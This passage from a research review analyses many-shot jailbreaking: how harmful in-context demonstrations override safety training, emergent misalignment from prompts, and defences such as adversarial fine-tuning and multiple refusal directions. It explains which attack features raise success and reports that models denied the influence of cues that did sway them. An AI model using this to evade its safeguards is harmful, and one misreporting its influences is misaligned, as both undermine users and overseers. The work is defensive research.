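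The offer to help also raised compliance by 9 to 16 percentage points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may make Gemma more cautious. A cue model can allow for this difference by fitting separate weights for each language model, but a researcher couldn't have predicted Gemma's response from Llama's and OLMo's.

### Do demonstrations carry over to new topics?

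Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 harmful questions about deception after demonstrations on other topics. Demonstrations about discrimination alone did not work. Demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as those about deception. The same pattern held for most categories they tested. They suggested that a long and varied enough prompt might work on almost any topic.

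A cue model with only a safe and a harmful mode can't easily explain this, but one with more hypotheses can. Suppose one hypothesis is an assistant that answers harmful requests only about discrimination, another is an assistant that answers them on every topic, and the first is nine times as probable as the second before any demonstrations. Demonstrations about discrimination fit both equally well, so the ratio stays at nine to one however many there are, and the probability of a harmful answer about deception can't exceed 10%. Demonstrations on several topics rule out the narrower assistant and remove this limit. Arora and colleagues' formula already allows for several hypotheses, although the version that forecast best had only two.

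*Posterior Reweighting* instead attributes the benefit of variety to avoiding the overlap between demonstrations on the same topic. With eight text demonstrations, GPT-5.4's attack success rate was 26.2% when they all came from one category and 41.9% when they came from eight. Gemini 3.5's rose from 27.5% to 43.7%. Both increases are about 0.7 in log-odds. Overlap could explain these results, but the penalty in the formula doesn't depend on the final question's topic. It would weaken eight demonstrations about discrimination equally whether the final question was about discrimination or deception.

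Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that varying the demonstrations did not consistently make attacks on Llama and Qwen models more effective. Harmless demonstrations also worked about as well as harmful ones, and better in the Llama models. This conflicts with the dilution that Dai and Patel measured in Llama-3.1-8B.

The experimental design may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues' main tests opened every prompt with a malicious instruction, which may have accounted for most of the effect and left little for the content of the demonstrations to add. They also used only 50 harmful requests. Their own explanation for why variety didn't help is that they took their examples from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones, so their examples may have been less novel to the models.

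### The same text as behaviour or as evidence

Harmful demonstrations can also affect answers to harmless questions. In emergent misalignment, a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues had earlier produced it with narrow examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*. Afonin and colleagues explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and instructions to prioritise the context made it stronger.

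Liu and colleagues tested whether reading harmful text is enough to cause this, or whether the model has to treat the text as behaviour to continue. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of bad advice, about either risky investments or extreme sports. In one version the advice appeared as an assistant's answers to earlier questions, and in the other as documents to consult. They then asked it 64 questions on mostly unrelated subjects, and another model judged whether Gemini's answers were coherent and misaligned.

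Across ten sets of financial advice, 30.6% of the answers were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents. The figures for sports were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gap remained when the researchers excluded every question related to money, physical risk, health or crime. Human raters who didn't know which condition each answer came from found a similar difference.

A further experiment used one set of financial advice and changed only its presentation.

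| Presentation of the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer format alone therefore had no effect. The instruction to continue produced no misaligned answers when the documents contained safe advice.

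As with the role-play attacks, the harmful content and the instruction could appear to interact even if their effects simply add in log-odds. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer start at −10, and the harmful content and the instruction each add 5. Either one alone gives a misaligned answer 0.7% of the time, and both together give one 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues had 70 answers per condition in the most carefully controlled version of this test, so if the rate were 0.7%, they would more likely than not have seen no misaligned answers.

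The source of the text mattered much more for Grok 4.1 than for Gemini. Grok gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when told to continue financial advice from its own earlier turns, and 1.0% when the same advice came from a tool. Gemini's rates were 52.4% and 44.8%. A cue model could represent this with a source term whose size varies by language model.

In a small screening test, Liu and colleagues found no misaligned answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, with either demonstrations or documents. A system message telling Gemini to treat the material as untrusted evidence reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 40–56% to zero in all four conditions where they tested it. They did not try attacks designed to get around that message.

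### Curves that fall

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations given to Gemini. Adding more did not steadily increase the effect.

| Demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| False beliefs | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

For financial advice, the log-odds of a misaligned answer fell by 2.1 as the number of demonstrations rose from 2 to 64. Liu and colleagues caution that they used only one set of contexts, so the fall could come from the particular examples or the length of the prompt rather than the number of demonstrations. If the fall also appears with other sets, it contradicts any model in which every harmful demonstration adds evidence for harmful behaviour.

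Kim and colleagues found that, with a malicious instruction in the prompt, attack success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the limit of about 128,000 tokens. They also varied the number of demonstrations while keeping the total length the same, by using longer or shorter ones. Success depended mainly on total length, and the number of demonstrations changed only the point at which success began to fall. In the Llama models, meaningless filler text produced success rates similar to or higher than those with harmful demonstrations.

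Adding the hypothesis that the prompt is an attack might explain the fall. A few bad examples could look like an ordinary request to continue a pattern, while dozens could look like an attack, and Gemini did refuse more often as the prompt grew. The later rise would need a separate effect of length, perhaps because safety training works less well near the model's limit. Forecasting from short prompts would also require predicting where the curve turns, which can't be determined from the early points.

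The first inappropriate piece of text can also lower answer quality far more than each later one. In *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with twenty pieces of background text and replaced some of the relevant pieces with fake news, hate speech, private data or false statements. They rotated the pieces through every position so that order would not affect the result. Qwen2's answer quality, on a 100-point scale, fell from 74.1 with no inappropriate pieces to 61.9 with one. Adding another 18 lowered it to 47.8, or about 0.8 points per piece.

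Wang and colleagues explain this with the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning. In that model, a signal gains strength in proportion to how far it is from its maximum, so each new piece of information adds the most strength when its kind is rare. A cue model can fit this pattern if it has diminishing returns or if it discounts the language model's prior when the first contrary evidence arrives. The study measured the quality of answers, not refusals, so it doesn't show that a single harmful demonstration would do similar damage to safety training.

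Evidence can push a model away from the option it favours. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked five families of models to choose between two options, such as which group of people to save. They then added a cue favouring one of the options, such as a stated preference, a survey result or three example choices. In the rescue choices, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went against the cue, compared with 10.5% in a test of social bias and only 0.2% in a set of everyday dilemmas.

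GPT-5.2 without reasoning accounted for many of these reversals. In the first two tests, about three quarters of its significant effects ran opposite to the cue. In a follow-up, models usually identified the cue correctly but denied that it had affected them, even when it had pushed them in the opposite direction. Some models' written reasoning suggests that they were resisting what they saw as unfair pressure.

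A fitted sum can give a cue a negative weight, but the weight also depended on which option the cue favoured. In rescue choices where a model already had a clear preference, cues against that preference backfired in 26.1% of significant cases, compared with 13.1% for cues supporting it. A researcher would therefore have to measure the cue in both directions, because reversing its wording doesn't reliably reverse its effect.

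These were moral choices, not harmful requests. Example choices were among the cues least likely to backfire. Reasoning more than tripled the examples' average effect in both the rescue choices and the bias test. In their written reasoning, models treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task. Reasoning did not strengthen emotional appeals or stated preferences in the same way, so researchers can't multiply all the weights measured without reasoning by one number to get the weights with reasoning.

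## Does safety training change the starting point or the response to evidence?

Safety training can make a model harder to override by making harmful answers less likely before the prompt contains any demonstrations, or by reducing the effect of each demonstration. Two models could do equally well on short prompts and still have very different crossover points, depending on which of these their training did.

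In the power law, the intercept *C* sets the starting point and the exponent *α* sets how fast the model responds to demonstrations. With no floor, the negative log-likelihood falls to a chosen level *t* after

*n* = (*C*/*t*)^(1/*α*)

demonstrations. The table uses a *t* of 1, which for a one-word answer means a probability of 37%.

| Effect of training | *C* | *α* | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
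| None | 10 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Doubles the intercept | 20 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Halves the exponent | 10 | 0.25 | 10,000 |

At about 300 tokens per demonstration, 400 demonstrations would fit in a 120,000-token prompt, while 10,000 would take three million tokens. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough for a model with a limited context window. They doubt it is a long-term solution, because an attacker can add another jailbreak that lowers the intercept again.

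The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted also has an exponent called *α*, but it is a different quantity from the exponent in the power law. Their formula gives the evidence from *N* demonstrations as *γN*^(1−*α*), so a higher *α* means slower learning, whereas in the power law a lower exponent means slower learning. The next table starts from the values in the earlier steering example, with a prior of −4, a *γ* of 1 and an *α* of 0.5.

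| Effect of training | Probability with no demonstrations | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 16 |
| Lowers the prior to −8 | 0.03% | 64 |
| Halves *γ* | 1.8% | 64 |
| Raises *α* to 0.75 | 1.8% | 256 |

A test without demonstrations would detect only the change in the prior, but the largest gain comes from the change in *α*. Such a test would also miss any training that made the model respond more strongly to demonstrations.

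### Ordinary training mostly moves the starting point

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Reinforcement learning usually rewards good responses while penalising the model for drifting too far from its earlier version. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for the ideal result, which for two possible answers becomes

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + *s*(*r*ₕ − *r*ₛ).

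Here *r*ₕ and *r*ₛ are the rewards for the harmful and the safe answer, and *s* is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. Preference optimisation is designed to reach the same result. If demonstrations don't change the gap between the rewards, training lowers the log-odds by the same amount at every prompt length.

Suppose a model without safety training has log-odds of −1 for the harmful answer with no demonstrations and +4 with fifty, and safety training subtracts 6 from both. The probability of the harmful answer falls from 27% to 0.1% with no demonstrations, but only from 98% to 12% with fifty. More demonstrations could bring it back up. Real training stops short of the ideal and includes few very long prompts, so its effect on them has to be measured.

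Anil and colleagues measured how the power law changed as a model went through general alignment training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent. Reinforcement learning can concentrate a model's probability on a few wordings, which would make any fixed reply less likely, whether or not it is harmful. The researchers ran experiments to rule this out as the main reason for the higher intercept.

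Each demonstration can add more evidence after safety training even if the exponent is unchanged. In the first table, going from one demonstration to four lowers the negative log-likelihood from 10 to 5 when the intercept is 10, and from 20 to 10 when it is 20. While the harmful answer is rare, each drop almost exactly equals the gain in log-odds, so the same demonstrations add twice as much evidence after training raises the intercept from 10 to 20. If training had changed only the prior, the negative log-likelihood would have fallen from 20 to 15. Once the harmful answer is likely, an unchanged exponent means that training shifts the log-odds by a constant amount. Anil and colleagues measured the probability of whole replies, and their curves don't show which of these cases applies.

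Arora and colleagues used their Bayesian formula to separate a model's prior for a task from its knowledge of the task, meaning the probabilities it would give to answers if it were sure of the task. They fine-tuned their small models on artificial text from only one of the five random processes, then tried to bring back the other four with demonstrations. Small amounts of fine-tuning strongly changed the prior but not the knowledge. The prior shifted abruptly towards the process used in fine-tuning once the amount of fine-tuning data passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models.

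Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Instruction tuning lowered the prior for harmful requests and for the three harmful personality traits, but enough demonstrations still brought the behaviour back. They conclude that instruction tuning changes only the prior, perhaps because developers use much less computation for it than for pretraining.

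The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The formulas fitted real models badly on harmful requests, so the fitted priors there are not very reliable. The instruction-tuned model also generally learned better from demonstrations than the base model, except on harmful requests. This pattern suggests that training changed more than the prior.

### Training can change the response too

In the artificial-text experiments, preference optimisation had broader effects than supervised fine-tuning. It changed the model's knowledge of all five processes and made correct answers less likely for the process it was supposed to favour. This is a known side effect of preference optimisation, which can make both preferred and rejected text less likely while widening the gap between them. However, the average error of the Bayesian formula rose from 0.028 before post-training to 0.070 after supervised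 fine-tuning and 0.085 after preference optimisation. The formula's estimates are therefore least reliable after preference optimisation, where they suggest the biggest change in knowledge.

Dai and Patel found a change in the response to evidence in a full-sized model. They repeated their tests of harmless demonstrations on versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from three stages of post-training. They used the coefficient β₂, which is positive if harmless demonstrations make the model more likely to answer a harmful request.

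| Latest training stage | β₂ | Change in the odds of compliance from 31 harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | +38% |
| Preference optimisation | −0.011 (not significant) | −4% |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.012 (not significant) | −4% |

After supervised fine-tuning, examples of ordinary helpfulness weakened the model's refusals. Preference optimisation removed this effect. Reinforcement learning then lowered compliance further without changing how the model responded to these examples, so it seems to have changed the starting point.

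Testing only plain requests could give the wrong impression of preference optimisation. In the smaller Olmo 3 model that Latif and colleagues tested, preference optimisation made unsafe answers to such requests more common. That result and Dai and Patel's come from different models, and Dai and Patel's comparison doesn't show whether preference optimisation also changed how strongly each harmful demonstration affects the model's answers.

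Dierking and colleagues measured the starting point and the response separately. They trained three models to prefer one side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as favouring the individual or the group. They recorded which side each model chose by default and whether it would switch when the prompt told it to. With supervised fine-tuning, the default moved almost entirely to the trained side within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The models also became worse at following instructions to take the other side as training continued. In reinforcement learning and preference optimisation, this decline was greater when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weaker.

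The models failed to switch mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched the instruction. Less often, they identified it but still gave the other answer. Further training only on identifying the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the new default, so the starting point and the response to evidence can change separately.

Making a model respond less to contrary instructions would help it maintain refusals, provided the effect were limited to harmful requests. In this experiment, the effect spread to topics that the researchers had left out of training. However, their training was deliberately one-sided, while commercial post-training combines many objectives, so the result may not apply to commercial models.

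A similar loss appears in ordinary instruction-tuned models. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between two uses of demonstrations. They can bring out something the model has already learned, such as how to solve a type of problem, or they can override what it would otherwise predict, for example by showing how one particular person answers survey questions. The paper compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on both uses.

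| Use of demonstrations | Comparisons | Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy | Instruction tuning significantly raised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding expectations | 76 | 35 | 7 |
| Bringing out existing abilities | 24 | 2 | 8 |

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create priors too strong for demonstrations to override. Their prompts were at most 1,024 tokens long, and at that length a stronger prior could look the same as a weaker response to evidence. Fine-tuning doesn't always make models worse at overriding their priors. When the researchers instead fine-tuned base models on sequences of examples from many people and random processes, the resulting models usually overrode their priors as well as the original base models did, and sometimes better.

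Training may also change the response to steering. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested a method for steering honesty on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage of training. In the version with explicit safety training, the steering score fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.6 after preference optimisation and 0.3 at the end. In the reasoning version, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 and then rose to 6.4. These scores are all low, and the base model scored zero, so the pattern is only suggestive.

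### Training against many-shot prompts

Developers can also train a model on the attack itself. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts with up to ten demonstrations, then tested it with up to 30. They also ran reinforcement learning on a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, replacing the usual safety prompts with many-shot attacks of up to ten demonstrations. In both cases the intercept rose, but the exponent barely changed and the floor of the power law did not move significantly. Raising the attacks' share of the reinforcement-learning prompts to as much as half made no qualitative difference.

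Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result with Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples, which included ordinary conversations, many-shot attacks followed by a good answer, and a few number puzzles meant to preserve in-context learning. The table shows how often two AI judges considered the model's replies appropriate after 48 harmful demonstrations, or 28 for the third set of questions.

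| Test set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 54–56% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 78–79% | 96% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 97–100% |

Fine-tuning also weakened the effect of adding demonstrations. On three of the four sets, harmful replies no longer became more likely as the researchers added more. On the first set they still did, and the researchers project that jailbroken replies would begin to appear at about 256 demonstrations, which would require a context window four times as long as the model's.

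Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier study to the role labels in their training data. Half of their training attacks used made-up labels for the user and the assistant, and a model fine-tuned without them did not generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length could be another reason. Their training attacks contained up to 49 or 65 demonstrations, depending on the set, and their tests stopped at 48, whereas Anil and colleagues tested prompts three times as long as any in training. A model might learn to resist attacks of every length it has seen but fail to resist longer ones. Similar training may also explain GPT-OSS-20B's nearly flat curve.

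The side effects of fine-tuning seem modest. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original, and its score on a general conversation test barely changed (7.73 against 7.85 out of 10). In long harmless conversations, though, the judges preferred the original model's replies 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's only 18% to 23%. The researchers attribute this to a change in style and expect more varied training conversations to reduce it.

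They tested in-context learning with a puzzle where the model had to work out from examples that it should label digits as odd or even. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original. But the model had no trained tendency to answer this puzzle differently, so the test doesn't show whether it can still learn from examples that contradict its expectations. Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction tuning tends to weaken this ability, and a defence against many-shot prompts seems especially likely to damage it.

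Ackerman and Panickssery also found a training method that was very effective at flattening the curves. They trained the model to predict the harmful replies inside the attack as well as the good answer at the end, so that the model would learn to tell the fake assistant apart from itself. They abandoned the method because the model might also have been learning the harmful behaviour.

If resistance to short attacks carries over to longer ones, developers would not need to train on every length. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied this for optimised suffixes. In a simplified model of in-context learning, they proved an error bound that depends on √*M*/*m*, where *M* is the length of the attack and *m* is the length used in training. Under this bound, defending against attacks four times as long would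 require training on attacks only twice as long. In experiments on five language models, training with 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%.

It is unclear whether this applies to demonstrations. An optimised suffix is a different kind of attack from a series of examples, and we can't tell from a bound on the error whether the exponent will fall. After training on prompts with ten demonstrations, Anil and colleagues' model still responded to additional ones at 30.

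Training a model to reason before it answers could help even if the training doesn't include the attack. Zaremba and colleagues found that reasoning usually weakened many-shot prompts in arithmetic tests, without any training against those prompts. In some cases a little more reasoning initially made the attack more successful, perhaps because the model needed some computation to follow what the attacker wanted. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that reasoning also protected smaller open models against instructions hidden in their input. But more reasoning made the models less robust if attackers could read it.

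Another approach changes how the model represents refusal. Coalson and Hong (2026) found in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that removing one direction from a model's activations was often enough to disable refusal, and that six jailbreaks all weakened this direction. They identified the direction, blocked it, and trained the model to refuse without it. They then repeated the process, blocking all the directions found so far, until the model had several independent ways to refuse.

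Across five models, this method cut the success rate of the six jailbreaks by 90–97%, to an average of 1.6%. The models still answered 88.5% of harmless requests. In the cue model, an attack would have to overcome several separate cues for refusal instead of one. Coalson and Hong didn't measure dose-response curves, so their results don't show whether the method would flatten the response to demonstrations.

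There may be a limit to how far any such training can go without making the model less useful. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, analyse small changes to a harmful request that keep its meaning but push the model from refusing towards answering. They prove that this push comes partly from basic components of the network, such as the step that rescales its activations. To cancel the push completely, the attention layers and other adaptable parts would have to offset these contributions while still supporting ordinary answers. The proof depends on assumptions about how the model represents harmful meaning, and it doesn't establish how much usefulness would be lost.

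### Must a long enough prompt always work?

The theorem of Wolf and colleagues explains why a lower starting point can't protect a model by itself. Besides splitting the model into a badly behaved and a well-behaved component, they give every sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour. Their theorem uses three quantities, which are unrelated to the same letters in the earlier formulas:

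- *α* is the weight of the badly behaved component before any prompt, and must be above zero.
- *β* is a minimum for the average evidence in a sentence from the badly behaved component. The evidence is the logarithm of the sentence's probability under that component divided by its probability under the other.
- *γ* is a negative score that the badly behaved component never exceeds on average, whatever the prompt.

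For any small number *ε*, there is then a prompt of

(1/*β*)(log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score below *γ* + *ε*. The proof builds the prompt from text that the badly behaved component would produce. Each sentence adds at least *β* on average to the log-odds of that component, which start at about −log(1/*α*). The theorem is therefore another sum of a prior and evidence.

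Experiments with Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 for log(1/*α*) and 5 to 20 for *β*. With log(1/*α*) at 20, *β* at 10 and *ε* at 0.01, the formula gives 2.6 sentences. If training reduced *α* from about two in a billion to four in a billion billion, the formula would give 4.6 sentences. In a test on Llama 2 13B, text from a copy trained to be disagreeable changed the chat model's behaviour after about three sentences, close to the theory's prediction.

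The same experiments suggest that alignment training may increase *β*. The estimate was five times as large for the chat model as for the base model on both behaviours tested. If so, training would make bad behaviour less likely at first but make each piece of contrary evidence count for more. A higher intercept with an unchanged exponent can imply the same pattern. Wolf and colleagues leave the increase in *β* as a conjecture. They couldn't extract the two components from a real model, so they used specially fine-tuned models as substitutes.

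They also proved versions of the theorem for models with protections. If a developer puts a safe text at the start of the prompt, the length of text the attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of the safe text. In a conversation, the model's own safe replies count as evidence against the attacker, who then has to write more. If the system generates *k* responses and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only (log *k*)/*β* more sentences. With a *β* of 10, choosing the best of 1,000 responses adds less than one sentence.

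The theorem's relevance to a real system depends mainly on *β*. Training can't easily reduce *α* to zero, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. But a model could learn to expect long runs of harmful examples from attackers. Such a prompt would then be about as probable under the well-behaved component as under the other component, so it would provide little evidence for either. This would protect the model only against prompts it recognised, and the theorem requires only one prompt that works.

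Wolf and colleagues also show that the result still holds if the evidence per sentence shrinks as a power of the prompt's length, but they note that limiting prompt length could in theory be a safeguard.

Claude 2.0's results on deception suggest how much such a limit could help. Doubling the number of demonstrations from 64 to 128 added 0.6 to the log-odds. A million-token window holds about 3,300 demonstrations of 300 tokens each, which is 4.7 further doublings. If each doubling still added 0.6, the log-odds would rise by another 2.8. A model that gave harmful answers less than about 6% of the time at 128 demonstrations would therefore still give them less than half the time when the window was full. This calculation assumes plain demonstrations, and a better-chosen prompt, or one that included another jailbreak, could need far fewer.

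The theorem covers a system that must return one of the model's responses, even if it can choose the best of many. It doesn't cover a filter outside the model that can return nothing, as OpenAI's did in the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker would have to find a prompt that both overrides the model and passes the filter, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.
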